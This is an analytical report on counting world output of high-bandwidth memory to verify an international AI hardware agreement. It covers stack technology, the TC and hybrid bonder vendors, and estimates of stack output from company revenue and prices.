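# Counting World Output of High-Bandwidth Memory from Its Few Suppliers and Stacking Tools

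## What high-bandwidth memory is and why an AI agreement might count it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking thin memory chips on top of one another. In almost every advanced AI chip, it sits right beside the processor and supplies it with data. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Because so few companies make a part that nearly every advanced AI chip needs, some people who design international agreements on AI think counting it might be a practical way to learn how much AI hardware the world adds each year.

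### Inside a stack

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The memory dies in an HBM stack are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer makes vertical electrical connections, called through-silicon vias or TSVs, through the dies to carry signals between layers. It then joins the dies, typically 8, 12 or 16, on top of a base die that manages data transfer to and from the processor.

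Memory companies make HBM separately from processors. As AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) explains, the two come together only later, in a step called advanced packaging. A packaging plant sets several HBM stacks and one or more processor dies side by side on a slab of silicon called an interposer. The finished package is an accelerator. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, for example, has two processor dies and eight stacks, each 12 memory dies high.

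The usual measure of an accelerator is its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. Accelerator arithmetic, the total FLOP/s of a set of accelerators, depends heavily on the precision of the numbers, so a FLOP/s figure means very little without a stated precision. For example, NVIDIA lists its current Rubin accelerator at 4 petaFLOP/s (4,000 trillion operations a second) with 16-bit numbers and at 35 petaFLOP/s for training in a 4-bit format.

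A processor sits idle when its memory can't supply data fast enough. NVIDIA's H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The processor therefore has to perform about 295 operations on each byte it fetches to stay fully busy, and many calculations don't reuse data often enough to do that. William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, when processor speeds were already growing faster than memory speeds.

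HBM eases the problem by moving data over many connections in parallel. Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* describes an HBM3E stack with 1,024 data pins, each carrying a little over 9.2 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second (TB/s). Connections that dense are practical only when the memory is next to the processor. Every major maker of AI chips now uses HBM, including Huawei, and according to AI Frontiers it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

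### Why a limit on AI hardware needs a production count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed proposal to use HBM in this way. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 total operations and require approval above 10^22. Total operations are speed multiplied by time, so enforcing the ban requires knowing where the fast chips are. Governments would have to place every cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared facility and file a register of these clusters, updated at least every 90 days. The threshold is 16 because, under optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two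 years to reach 10^24.

A register covers only the chips a government has found and chosen to declare. To judge whether it is complete, an inspector needs an independent count of the accelerators the world's factories have made, less those destroyed. If factories have made a million and the registers list 900,000, 100,000 are missing. Outside analysts cannot account for all the chips today. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, cite data from the research group Epoch AI on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

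One reason to count HBM rather than processors is that almost all of it goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that four designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The production lines that make AI processors also make other chips, such as those for smartphones, so anyone counting logic wafers has to separate the AI processors from a much larger total. Counting HBM avoids most of that sorting. TSMC's advanced packaging, which the company calls CoWoS, is another candidate for counting, since the same estimate puts the four designers' share of it above 90% as well.

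### Stacks, gigabytes and bandwidth

"World HBM output" could mean the number of stacks, their total capacity in gigabytes, or their total bandwidth, and these measures quickly diverge.

Micron's 8-high HBM3E stack holds 24 gigabytes (GB), and its 12-high stack holds 36 GB. If one plant ships a million 8-high stacks and another ships a million 12-high stacks, either shipment would equip 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. But the second shipment contains 36 million GB rather than 24 million, and 12 million memory dies rather than 8 million. Two generations of NVIDIA accelerator, Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, also use eight stacks each, but Blackwell has 192 GB and Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB.

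Both of Micron's stacks have the same bandwidth, because bandwidth depends on the number and speed of the pins, not on the height of the stack.

A stack's height doesn't determine its capacity either. Samsung (2026) has begun shipping samples of a 12-high stack of the HBM4E generation that holds 48 GB, a third more than Micron's 12-high stack, because each die stores more. The HBM4 standard from JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, allows stacks of 4, 8, 12 or 16 dies, and dies of 24 or 32 gigabits (3 or 4 GB). A stack that meets the standard can therefore hold from 12 to 64 GB.

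Bandwidth changes the most of the three measures. A later version of Micron's *High-bandwidth memory* lists an HBM4 stack with the same height and 36 GB capacity as its predecessor but 2.3 times the bandwidth.

| Product | Memory dies | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron HBM3E | 8 | 24 GB | over 1.2 TB/s |
| Micron HBM3E | 12 | 36 GB | over 1.2 TB/s |
| Micron HBM4 | 12 | 36 GB | over 2.8 TB/s |
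| Samsung HBM4E | 12 | 48 GB | up to 3.6 TB/s |

Bandwidth can change while a product is still being designed. NVIDIA first advertised Rubin at 13 TB/s, and SemiAnalysis later reported 22 TB/s after NVIDIA asked memory makers for faster pins. NVIDIA's current specification lists 19.2 TB/s. The capacity stayed at 288 GB throughout.

From here on, "output" means finished stacks unless another unit is stated. Each accelerator design holds a fixed number of stacks, so dividing the stack count by that number gives the maximum number of accelerators that could be built. A stack also leaves the memory plant whole and remains identifiable afterwards. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes how analysts extracted a Micron stack from a finished Blackwell Ultra accelerator and examined its layers with X-rays and cross-sections. However, stacks are getting taller and denser,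 so total memory capacity can grow even when the stack count is flat. Any reported count should therefore include the stack height and die capacity.

The draft treaty would also require a cluster to be declared if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. NVIDIA's H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, so ten H200s would exceed the memory threshold while staying well below the arithmetic threshold.

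Memory dies and stacks are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers estimated that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, if 70% of the packaged accelerators work. These figures are consistent only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million individual dies, stacked eight high, would make 875,000 stacks, enough for roughly 77,000 working accelerators.

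A counting rule also has to define HBM. JEDEC has been preparing a standard for a variant called SPHBM4, which puts the same DRAM dies as HBM4 on a different base die so it can use a cheaper, ordinary package. A treaty that defined HBM by its packaging might not cover this variant.

### The claim that memory production is easy to monitor

Scher and colleagues describe HBM as "dominated by two or three companies" and list it with similar bottlenecks. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. They conclude that this supply chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", though they note that China has an emerging one. They suggest that monitoring HBM production together with logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly would be a good start.

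Their draft treaty would require monitoring to begin at fabrication, with HBM named explicitly, and to follow each new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. If inspectors could not track the chips, production would halt until they could. The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year at a level that allows for replacing old chips and modest growth but not for stockpiling. The cap would not apply to memory. Scher and colleagues say that HBM matters less to AI training than operations per second do, so a memory count in their scheme would mainly be a check on the other counts.

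Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored users, and finding chips that are already hidden. HBM belongs to the second problem. They argue that monitoring production is feasible because only three firms make HBM, and because logic, packaging and lithography are similarly concentrated. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether, because there are only a handful of plants to shut. They also judge that nobody today could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because such a plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for the next few years.

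These arguments are reasonable, but they rest more on market structure than on any trial of counting. Koopmanschap and Barten say they treat their monitoring regime as technically sufficient, and they leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. The claim that only three firms make HBM is also slightly too strong. AI Frontiers puts the three companies' share of HBM wafer production at 97%, and reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT was manufacturing an older generation of HBM in early 2026.

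### Three different counting tasks

Feasible monitoring could mean any of three tasks, and a small number of suppliers helps with some of them far more than with others.

An analyst with no special access can estimate output from published accounts, trade data and accelerator specifications. This is easier because there are few companies to study. SK Hynix alone took about 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures relayed by Asianet Newsable. However, the resulting estimate may not be a stack count. Epoch AI measured the HBM supply in dollars, starting from Micron's public statements that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Converting dollars to stacks requires prices and a product mix, and an error in either makes the count wrong.

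When a company or government declares how many stacks a plant made, inspectors with some right of access try to verify the figure. They can see far more than an outside analyst, but they also face a party that may want to deceive them, which is seldom a worry when reading audited accounts. The concentration of production also helps here, since inspectors would have few sites to cover.

Having few suppliers helps much less with detecting an undeclared plant. Inspectors have no declaration to check and no address to visit, and they can learn nothing about a fourth company from a perfect count at the three known ones. Even a small fourth producer, which is the likely case, could supply many accelerators. If, for illustration, the world made 10 million stacks a year and 3% came from outside the three companies, those 300,000 stacks could fill 37,500 accelerators that use eight stacks each, before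 any packaging losses. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, and AI Frontiers treats it as roughly comparable to an H100. The draft treaty's limit for an undeclared cluster is 16. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, and by that standard a 3% gap is large.

The fallback of halting production runs into the same difficulty. A halt requires a complete list of plants, though not a count of the stacks each one makes. Solving Koopmanschap and Barten's third problem, finding hidden capacity, won't produce that list, because the problem concerns existing chips and the buildings that house them. For secret factories, they rely on the difficulty of building one, and they suggest that governments track chip-making equipment as well as chips. For HBM, that equipment includes the machines that join the dies into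 a stack.

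## How memory stacks are bonded and who makes the machines

Chipmakers also use most of the machines that make HBM stacks for other products. The bonder, which aligns and joins dies, is the most specific to HBM, and only a few companies make it. How much analysts can learn about HBM output by counting bonders depends on each memory company's joining method, because the methods need different machines and run at different speeds.

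### From wafer to stack

To make HBM, a plant first builds memory cells on a wafer with the same lithography, deposition and etching tools it uses for other DRAM. An outsider's estimate of how many wafers the plant starts each month doesn't show how many will become HBM. An HBM wafer also holds fewer gigabytes than an ordinary DRAM wafer, because each die gives up space to its vertical connections. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that SK Hynix's DDR4, a standard type of DRAM, stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16. HBM3 therefore holds about 54% as much memory in the same area.

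Making the TSVs is the first step that sets HBM apart from ordinary DRAM. An etcher cuts holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*), and deposition and plating tools fill them with metal. These tools are the main addition to an ordinary DRAM line, so the industry now quotes HBM capacity as the number of wafers a company can put through them. But TSV tools are also used for interposers and many other advanced packages.

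The top die in each stack needs no TSVs because nothing sits above it, so a 12-high stack has only 11 memory dies with TSVs. Dividing a count of these dies by 12 instead of 11 would undercount the stacks by about 8%. For 8-high stacks, dividing by 8 instead of 7 would undercount them by 12.5%.

Next the plant thins the wafer. A temporary bonder attaches the wafer to a carrier for support, a grinder removes silicon from the back, and another etching step exposes the buried ends of the TSVs. Plating tools add small metal bumps to both faces, and optical inspection machines check the shape of the bumps. The plant then cuts the wafer into dies. An inspector could count wafers or good dies at any of these points, but none of these machines shows that a plant makes HBM. For example, the Japanese company DISCO, which leads the market for assembly and packaging equipment in Yole Group's *Semiconductor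 Back End Equipment Market Monitor* (2026), sells grinders and saws across the chip industry. Temporary bonders are easy to confuse with the bonders that build stacks, so a list of bonders should name each machine's model.

The base die might be the easiest part to count, because every stack has exactly one, whatever its height. Memory companies used to make base dies on their own DRAM lines. Zakaria reports that SK Hynix and Samsung moved to logic processes for HBM4, while Micron kept a DRAM process for HBM4 and turned to TSMC for HBM4E. When an outside foundry makes the base dies, the number of stacks can't exceed the foundry's shipments plus any existing stock, and the memory company doesn't control the foundry's records. This check is weaker for Samsung, which has its own foundry.

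The bonder then places memory dies one at a time on the base dies, which are usually still part of an uncut wafer. The plant fills the gaps between dies, seals the stacks in a molding compound, cuts them apart and tests them. Only the stacks that pass count as output. Molding presses and memory testers handle other products too, so an inspector would learn much more from the test records than from the number of testers.

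One failed joint can ruin a whole stack. An 8-high stack has eight joints, including the one to the base die. If each joint succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of 8-high stacks survive bonding, compared with 89% of 12-high stacks and 85% of 16-high stacks. Patel and colleagues use the same 99% example but give 87% for 12-high stacks, slightly below the 89% calculated here. They add that real losses grow faster with height than this calculation implies, because a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can ruin a taller stack.

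### Joining dies with bumps

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression bonding with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). Thermocompression (TC) bonding joins dies through their metal bumps with heat and pressure. In TC-NCF, an insulating film lies between each pair of dies. The bonder picks up a die, aligns it with the stack and presses it down with a heated head. The solder on the bumps melts while the film flows into the gaps and hardens. The bonder repeats this cycle for every layer. The pressure keeps thin dies flat, since they tend to warp, but it can also damage the bumps.

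SK Hynix uses mass reflow with molded underfill, or MR-MUF. It assembles each stack, then heats a batch of stacks together so that all the solder joints form at once. A single molding step fills the gaps and covers the stack. Patel and colleagues explain that this is much more productive than running a full thermocompression cycle for every layer. It also puts less stress on the bumps, so SK Hynix can add dummy bumps that carry no signal but help remove heat. The molding compound conducts heat better than the film. SK Hynix developed the compound with the Japanese company NAMICS, and Zakaria describes their supply deal as exclusive, so NAMICS's shipments could be another check on SK Hynix's output.

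The weakness of MR-MUF is warping, because no heated head holds each die flat while its joints form. SK Hynix's advanced MR-MUF addresses this by adding a temporary bonding step before the batch heating.

SK Hynix buys many TC bonders, although Patel and colleagues write that it has been able to sidestep TC bonding. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025), citing the Korean outlet The Elec, put the number in use for HBM4 at about fifty. In SK Hynix's method, the bonder lightly fixes each die in place, and later heating makes the permanent joints. Both methods therefore need a TC bonder, but SK Hynix's places lower demands on it.

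Suppose, for illustration, that a bonding head needs 10 seconds for a full thermocompression cycle and 3 seconds to fix a die in place. A 12-high stack would occupy the head for 120 seconds with film, as at Micron, and 36 seconds with mass reflow, as at SK Hynix. The same number of machines could then make over three times as many stacks at SK Hynix as at Micron, so any calculation of output from machines has to treat the companies separately.

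### Joining dies without bumps

Hybrid bonding directly joins copper pads and the insulator around them. The plant polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, cleans them, treats them with plasma and brings them together. The insulating surfaces stick on contact. Heating then makes the copper pads expand and fuse.

The main advantage of hybrid bonding for HBM is that more dies fit into a stack of the same height, because there are no bumps to leave gaps between them. However, it requires more precise alignment. Patel and colleagues put the TSVs in current stacks about 40 micrometres apart, so a TC bonder has to align dies to within a few micrometres, or a little under one. Besi (2026), a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, has completed a prototype that places dies to within 50 nanometres, or 0.05 micrometres. Surfaces also have to be extremely clean, because a small particle can hold them apart.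 According to Patel and colleagues, acceptable yields are difficult and expensive to reach even with two layers, and HBM would need 16 or more.

In one version, die-to-wafer bonding, the machine places individual dies, as a TC bonder does. The plant can test the dies first and leave out the bad ones, but the work is slow. In the other, wafer-to-wafer bonding, the machine joins two whole wafers before cutting. This is much faster because it makes hundreds of joints between dies in one operation, but every bad die ends up in a stack. If 95% of the dies on each wafer are good, only 54% of 12-high stacks would contain 12 good memory dies, before any losses from the bonding itself. The dies also have to be the same size on every wafer.

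Neither version of hybrid bonding uses a TC bonder, so even a complete list of TC bonders would miss a hybrid bonding line. The two versions also need different machines. Companies such as EV Group in Austria and Tokyo Electron in Japan make wafer-to-wafer bonders, which image sensor makers already use in volume. The vendors now competing for HBM orders mostly sell die-to-wafer machines.

### Who sells TC bonders

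Hanmi Semiconductor of South Korea is by far the largest seller of TC bonders for HBM. The best public breakdown of the market comes from TechInsights and covers the first three quarters of 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) gives the shares and Hanmi's revenue in dollars, which imply a total market of about $348 million. Multiplying that total by each of the other vendors' shares gives their revenues.

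| Vendor | Share of revenue | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi | 71.2% | $247.7 million |
| SEMES | 13.1% | about $46 million |
| ASMPT | 5.6% | about $19 million |
| Yamaha Robotics | 5.6% | about $19 million |
| Others | 4.5% | about $16 million |

Hanmi released these figures itself, but they are consistent with its accounts. Digital Today (2026) reports that Hanmi's revenue was 576.7 billion won in 2025, including 83 billion in the fourth quarter, which leaves about 494 billion for the first three quarters. The TechInsights figure for TC bonders, about 366 billion won, would be 74% of that, which is plausible for a company that also sells other equipment.

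SEMES, the second-largest vendor, is a subsidiary of Samsung. Its sales records could help an outside analyst, but they would not be an independent check on what Samsung declares.

Hanmi has also claimed a 90% share of TC bonders for NVIDIA's HBM3E since 2024, and it is targeting 95% for HBM4 and HBM5 through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"20 Trillion Won Bonder Market" LG and Hanwha Join* (2025). The 90% figure probably leaves out much of what SEMES sold to Samsung, and excluding SEMES from the TechInsights data raises Hanmi's share from 71.2% to 82%. Older machines may account for some of the remaining gap. Hanmi was SK Hynix's only supplier until late 2024, so it could easily have a larger share of the machines in use than of recent sales.

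The 95% target already looks doubtful at SK Hynix. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that ASMPT, a Singapore-based company, had supplied roughly half of the fifty or so TC bonders SK Hynix was using to make HBM4. SK Hynix had just ordered seven more from ASMPT, at about 4 billion won each, and was likely to order about 100 machines in March 2026, though the split between vendors was undecided. A third supplier, Hanwha Semitech, won a contract worth 21 billion won in March 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily, but SK Hynix wasn't using its machines in December 2025.

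These numbers fit poorly with the TechInsights breakdown. Twenty-five ASMPT machines at 4 billion won each would cost 100 billion won, or about $68 million, which is over three times the nine-month revenue from HBM bonders that TechInsights attributes to ASMPT. Deliveries outside those nine months could explain the difference, since SK Hynix ordered dozens of ASMPT machines in October 2024. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that those machines did not work for SK Hynix's 12-high HBM3E, but TrendForce relays SK Hynix's statement that they helped bring it to mass production.

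In April 2025 Hanmi withdrew about 60 engineers from SK Hynix's plants, apparently to protest SK Hynix's order from Hanwha, a new competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that without Hanmi's service, SK Hynix would within months, if not weeks, have been unable to ship its most important products. SK Hynix placed a small new order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. The episode shows how closely a vendor stays involved after a sale. Its service staff know which machines are running and where, which is useful to anyone trying to count them. Hanmi and Hanwha were still in court over TC bonder patents in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*).

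Public information for 2026 shows which vendors are gaining orders but doesn't give comparable market shares. Hanmi was still citing a 71.2% share in February. According to Yole Group, the Korean vendors' TC bonder sales paused in the first quarter because memory companies had largely equipped their HBM3E lines and were still placing orders for HBM4. Hanmi then won a new order from SK Hynix. TC bonders helped Hanwha Semitech return to profit in the second quarter (Fan, 2026, *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable*). ASMPT continued to receive repeat orders from HBM makers, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of its half-year call.

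Two more companies are trying to enter the HBM bonder market. The American company Kulicke & Soffa told investors in late 2025 that it was about to ship its first HBM bonder to a US customer, for HBM4E (Statementdog, *庫力索法 (KLIC) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Besi sells a TC bonder called TC Next, which had five customers in logic, memory and photonics by the end of 2025. Hanmi's lead may well have shrunk, but these reports don't show by how much.

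Revenue shares are also a poor guide to the number of machines. MarketPublishers, a reseller of market reports and not a strong source, lists sales of 152 TC bonders for HBM in 2024 at an average of $1.2 million each. The $348 million market of early 2025 would represent 290 machines at that price, but about 130 at the 4 billion won per machine that SK Hynix reportedly paid ASMPT. Each of the ASMPT bonders has two bonding heads, which may explain part of the price difference and would make a count of heads more useful than a count of machines.

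TC bonders are also used for products other than HBM. In July 2026 ASMPT received bulk orders for more than 50 TC bonders from packaging contractors that assemble logic chips. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) describes Hanmi machines that place processors and finished HBM stacks on an interposer. These are different models from Hanmi's HBM machines, so an inspector with vendor records could tell them apart, but an analyst who sees only total TC bonder revenue could not. This problem will grow as more TC bonders go to logic packaging.

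### Who sells hybrid bonders

Besi leads the market for die-to-wafer hybrid bonders. Its cumulative orders grew from over 150 machines at the end of 2025 to over 215 by September 2026, according to Besi's *Press Releases* (2026). The total covers every use, including logic chips and optical links. By the end of 2025, one logic customer had installed 30 of the machines on six production lines that Besi built with Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker. In October 2026, Applied announced it would raise its stake in Besi to about 20%. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026) reports that the partnership now includes TC bonding.

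Besi's HBM business is still mostly development. In the third quarter of 2026, a leading memory company ordered both hybrid bonders and TC Next machines to work on current and future HBM designs. Sean (2026) points out in *What Does Besi Do?* that an order for development does not mean that anyone has shipped a hybrid-bonded stack. The figure of 215 also counts orders rather than deliveries, and Besi doesn't report how much of its revenue comes from hybrid bonding.

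Several companies want to challenge Besi:

- ASMPT already sells hybrid bonders and planned to deliver some to HBM customers in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025).
- Hanwha Semitech has worked with SK Hynix on hybrid bonding since 2021. SK Hynix was evaluating Hanwha's second-generation machine, the SHB2 Nano, on a production line in July 2026, as Yu (2026), in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race*, reports.
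- SEMES is building hybrid bonders for its parent company, Samsung, according to TrendForce.
- Hanmi is spending 100 billion won on a hybrid bonder factory in Incheon and plans to release a machine by the end of 2027.
- LG Electronics, a newcomer to this equipment, began development in 2025 and aims for mass production by 2028.

Samsung has the largest publicly reported plan for using these machines in HBM. Wang (2026), in *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*, cites a report in The Elec that Samsung is preparing a die-to-wafer line with about 50 bonders at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. Fifty machines would be almost a quarter of all the hybrid bonders that customers have ever ordered from Besi. Price talks had dragged on, and Samsung was considering Korean suppliers instead of Besi. The line is for both HBM and logic chips, so even a confirmed machine count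 would not directly give its HBM capacity.

### Which generation will need hybrid bonding

Forecasts of when HBM will adopt hybrid bonding have repeatedly slipped. The industry first discussed it for HBM4 and then for HBM4E. In 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that Samsung would begin trial production of hybrid-bonded HBM4 by the end of that year and that SK Hynix would adopt the method for HBM4E. Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, thought it unnecessary before HBM6, two generations after the HBM4 family.

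Much of the disagreement is about how tall a stack may be. JEDEC raised the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4, which made room for 16 layers with bumps. GuruFocus' *BE Semiconductor Falls on HBM Standard Change Concerns* describes a March 2026 report that JEDEC members, including Samsung and SK Hynix, were discussing a further increase. Besi's shares fell because a higher limit would let memory companies keep their TC bonders for longer. But as Patel and colleagues explain, 775 micrometres is also the standard thickness of a silicon wafer, and an HBM stack has to be level with the processor beside it. A taller stack would therefore require thicker logic wafers, which current equipment cannot accept, or some way of raising the processor.

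Cost is another reason to wait. Kwak put the price of a hybrid bonder at over 10 billion won, more than twice that of a TC bonder. The Korean outlet News1 gave a price of only 4 billion won when it reported a forecast that hybrid bonding would account for about half of HBM production by 2028, creating a market of 2.8 trillion won. That market would amount to 700 machines at News1's price and fewer than 280 at Kwak's. Besi has taken orders for about 215 in total, for all types of chip, so the forecast looks very optimistic at the lower price and still ambitious at the higher one.

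Hanmi and Besi both have a commercial interest in this argument, since Hanmi earns most of its revenue from TC bonders and Besi's growth depends partly on hybrid bonding. Besi's latest statement is still fairly cautious. According to Sean, Besi said in October 2026 that memory shortages had prolonged the use of lower stacks, which need hybrid bonding less, and that it expected adoption over the next two years. Toolmakers also seem to be preparing for a late switch. *South Korean suppliers ramp up hybrid bonding R&D beyond HBM5* (Daniel, 2026) places the Korean vendors' research after HBM5. TC bonders now account for most HBM production and probably will through HBM4. Samsung or SK Hynix could produce small numbers of hybrid-bonded stacks well before the method becomes standard.

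### Will the change leave fewer vendors to watch?

Hybrid bonding is harder than TC bonding, so in the short run fewer companies may master it. Besi has a long lead, and a memory company that wanted a large hybrid bonding line today would have few other proven suppliers. If most early orders went to Besi, its delivery records would cover most of the new lines.

Moving to hybrid bonding wouldn't shorten the list of vendors much, though. Seven companies sell TC bonders for HBM or are trying to: Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT, Yamaha, Hanwha, Kulicke & Soffa and Besi. Five of them are also working on hybrid bonders, and LG would be a sixth vendor of those machines. Memory companies have good reason to help the newcomers, because competition lowers prices and protects buyers from a repeat of Hanmi's walkout.

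The two kinds of machine will also be used together for years. A plant that buys hybrid bonders for its tallest stacks can keep its TC bonders for the rest, so an inspector would need sales and service records from all eight companies, plus any Chinese toolmakers. If a memory company chose wafer-to-wafer bonding, the inspector would also need records from the makers of those machines. The list of vendors will most likely get longer, at least until the end of the decade, with a growing share of their machines going to customers that do not make memory.

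## Estimating output from company accounts, trade records and accelerator shipments

A bonder count can at best show how many stacks a plant could make. To estimate how many were actually made, an analyst without inside access has to rely on company accounts, customs records and accelerator sales. Accounts and customs records record dollar values rather than numbers of stacks. Accelerator sales can be converted to stacks more directly, but the analyst has to allow for packaging losses, delays and unsold stock.

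### Scaling up from one company's revenue

Epoch AI starts from a company whose HBM revenue it can work out, then scales up to the world:

world HBM revenue = one company's HBM revenue ÷ that company's share of world HBM revenue

Epoch AI takes revenue from company statements and market shares from Counterpoint Research. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew by nearly 50% in the third and reached nearly $2 billion in the fourth. SK Hynix said HBM made up roughly 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth, so Epoch AI multiplies the company's DRAM revenue by those percentages.

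Micron's last figure, $2 billion for roughly June to August 2025, can be divided by the company's market share to estimate the world market. Moon (2026), in *Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in HBM revenue, analysis suggests*, gives Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2025 as 64% for SK Hynix and 15% for Samsung, which leaves 21% for Micron. Dividing $2 billion by 0.21 gives about $9.5 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate for July to September is also $9.5 billion, but the close agreement is partly luck because the periods don't quite match.

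Epoch AI's full series shows a market that more than quadrupled in two years, with one dip at the start of 2025.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Sum | $18.4 billion | $35.1 billion |

For each quarter, Epoch AI chooses the company it considers most informative, then checks the quarters against Micron's annual industry totals of $18 billion and $35 billion. Goldman Sachs put the 2025 total at $36 billion. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter, though they are still estimates because Micron knows its own sales but has to estimate those of its two larger rivals.

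Epoch AI cautions that the memory companies don't consistently report HBM revenue separately, that analysts disagree about market shares, and that the quarterly figures rely heavily on Counterpoint. An error in market share matters more when the analyst starts from a smaller supplier. If Micron's share were 18% rather than 21%, the world market in the example would be $11.1 billion, or 17% larger. The same three-point error in SK Hynix's 64% share would change the total by only 5%. SK Hynix is therefore the safer starting point, provided its revenue is known equally well. But "roughly 30%" of DRAM revenue could mean 28% or 32%, which would change the estimate by about 7% either way.

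The method is also partly circular. Counterpoint has to estimate every company's revenue to calculate a share, so it must already have a world total. An analyst who divides a different revenue figure by Counterpoint's share gets a total that mixes two estimates and may match neither.

Estimating SK Hynix's HBM revenue from its DRAM revenue has become harder since 2024 because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports TrendForce's estimate that SK Hynix earned $55.3 billion from DRAM in the third quarter of 2026. The investment research firm Bernstein puts its HBM revenue for that quarter at $7.6 billion, or about 14% of the total. At that level, an error of two percentage points in HBM's share changes the HBM revenue estimate by about 14%, compared with 5% when HBM was 40% of DRAM revenue.

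### From dollars to stacks

Converting revenue into stacks takes two more numbers:

stacks = revenue ÷ (price per gigabyte × gigabytes per stack)

HBM revenue in the last quarter of Epoch AI's series was $11.2 billion. *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026) gives TrendForce's average price across all generations in 2026 as $1.74 per gigabit, the unit the industry usually uses for HBM prices. At eight gigabits to the gigabyte, that is $13.92 per gigabyte. This price is for the following year, but it is a reasonable stand-in because it falls within the $12 to $15 that Epoch AI uses for the older HBM2E generation. Dividing $11.2 billion by $13.92 gives 805 million GB.

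The number of stacks depends on the mix of 24 GB and 36 GB stacks. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell Ultra, which uses 36 GB stacks, made up 63% of the accelerators NVIDIA sold that quarter. If the others used 24 GB stacks and the rest of the market had a similar mix, the average stack held about 32 GB and world sales for the quarter were about 25 million stacks.

The table shows how far that figure moves with other prices and stack sizes.

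| Price per GB | Total capacity | Stacks if all held 36 GB | Stacks if all held 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | 933 million GB | 25.9 million | 38.9 million |
| $13.92 | 805 million GB | 22.3 million | 33.5 million |
| $15.00 | 747 million GB | 20.7 million | 31.1 million |

The estimated count is inversely proportional to the assumed price, so a price that is 20% too low makes the count 25% too high. At an average of 32 GB per stack, lowering the price from $15 to $12 per gigabyte raises the estimate from 23 million stacks to 29 million. Stack size can matter even more, because a market made up only of 8-high stacks would contain 50% more stacks than a 12-high market of the same value.

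Prices will be a bigger problem in 2027, when TrendForce expects the average to rise 121%, to $3.84 per gigabit. Applying the 2026 price to 2027 revenue would then give more than twice as many gigabytes as the companies sold. Expected prices also vary widely by product, from $2.30 per gigabit for the cheapest HBM3E to more than $5 for HBM4E, with HBM4 between $3 and $5.

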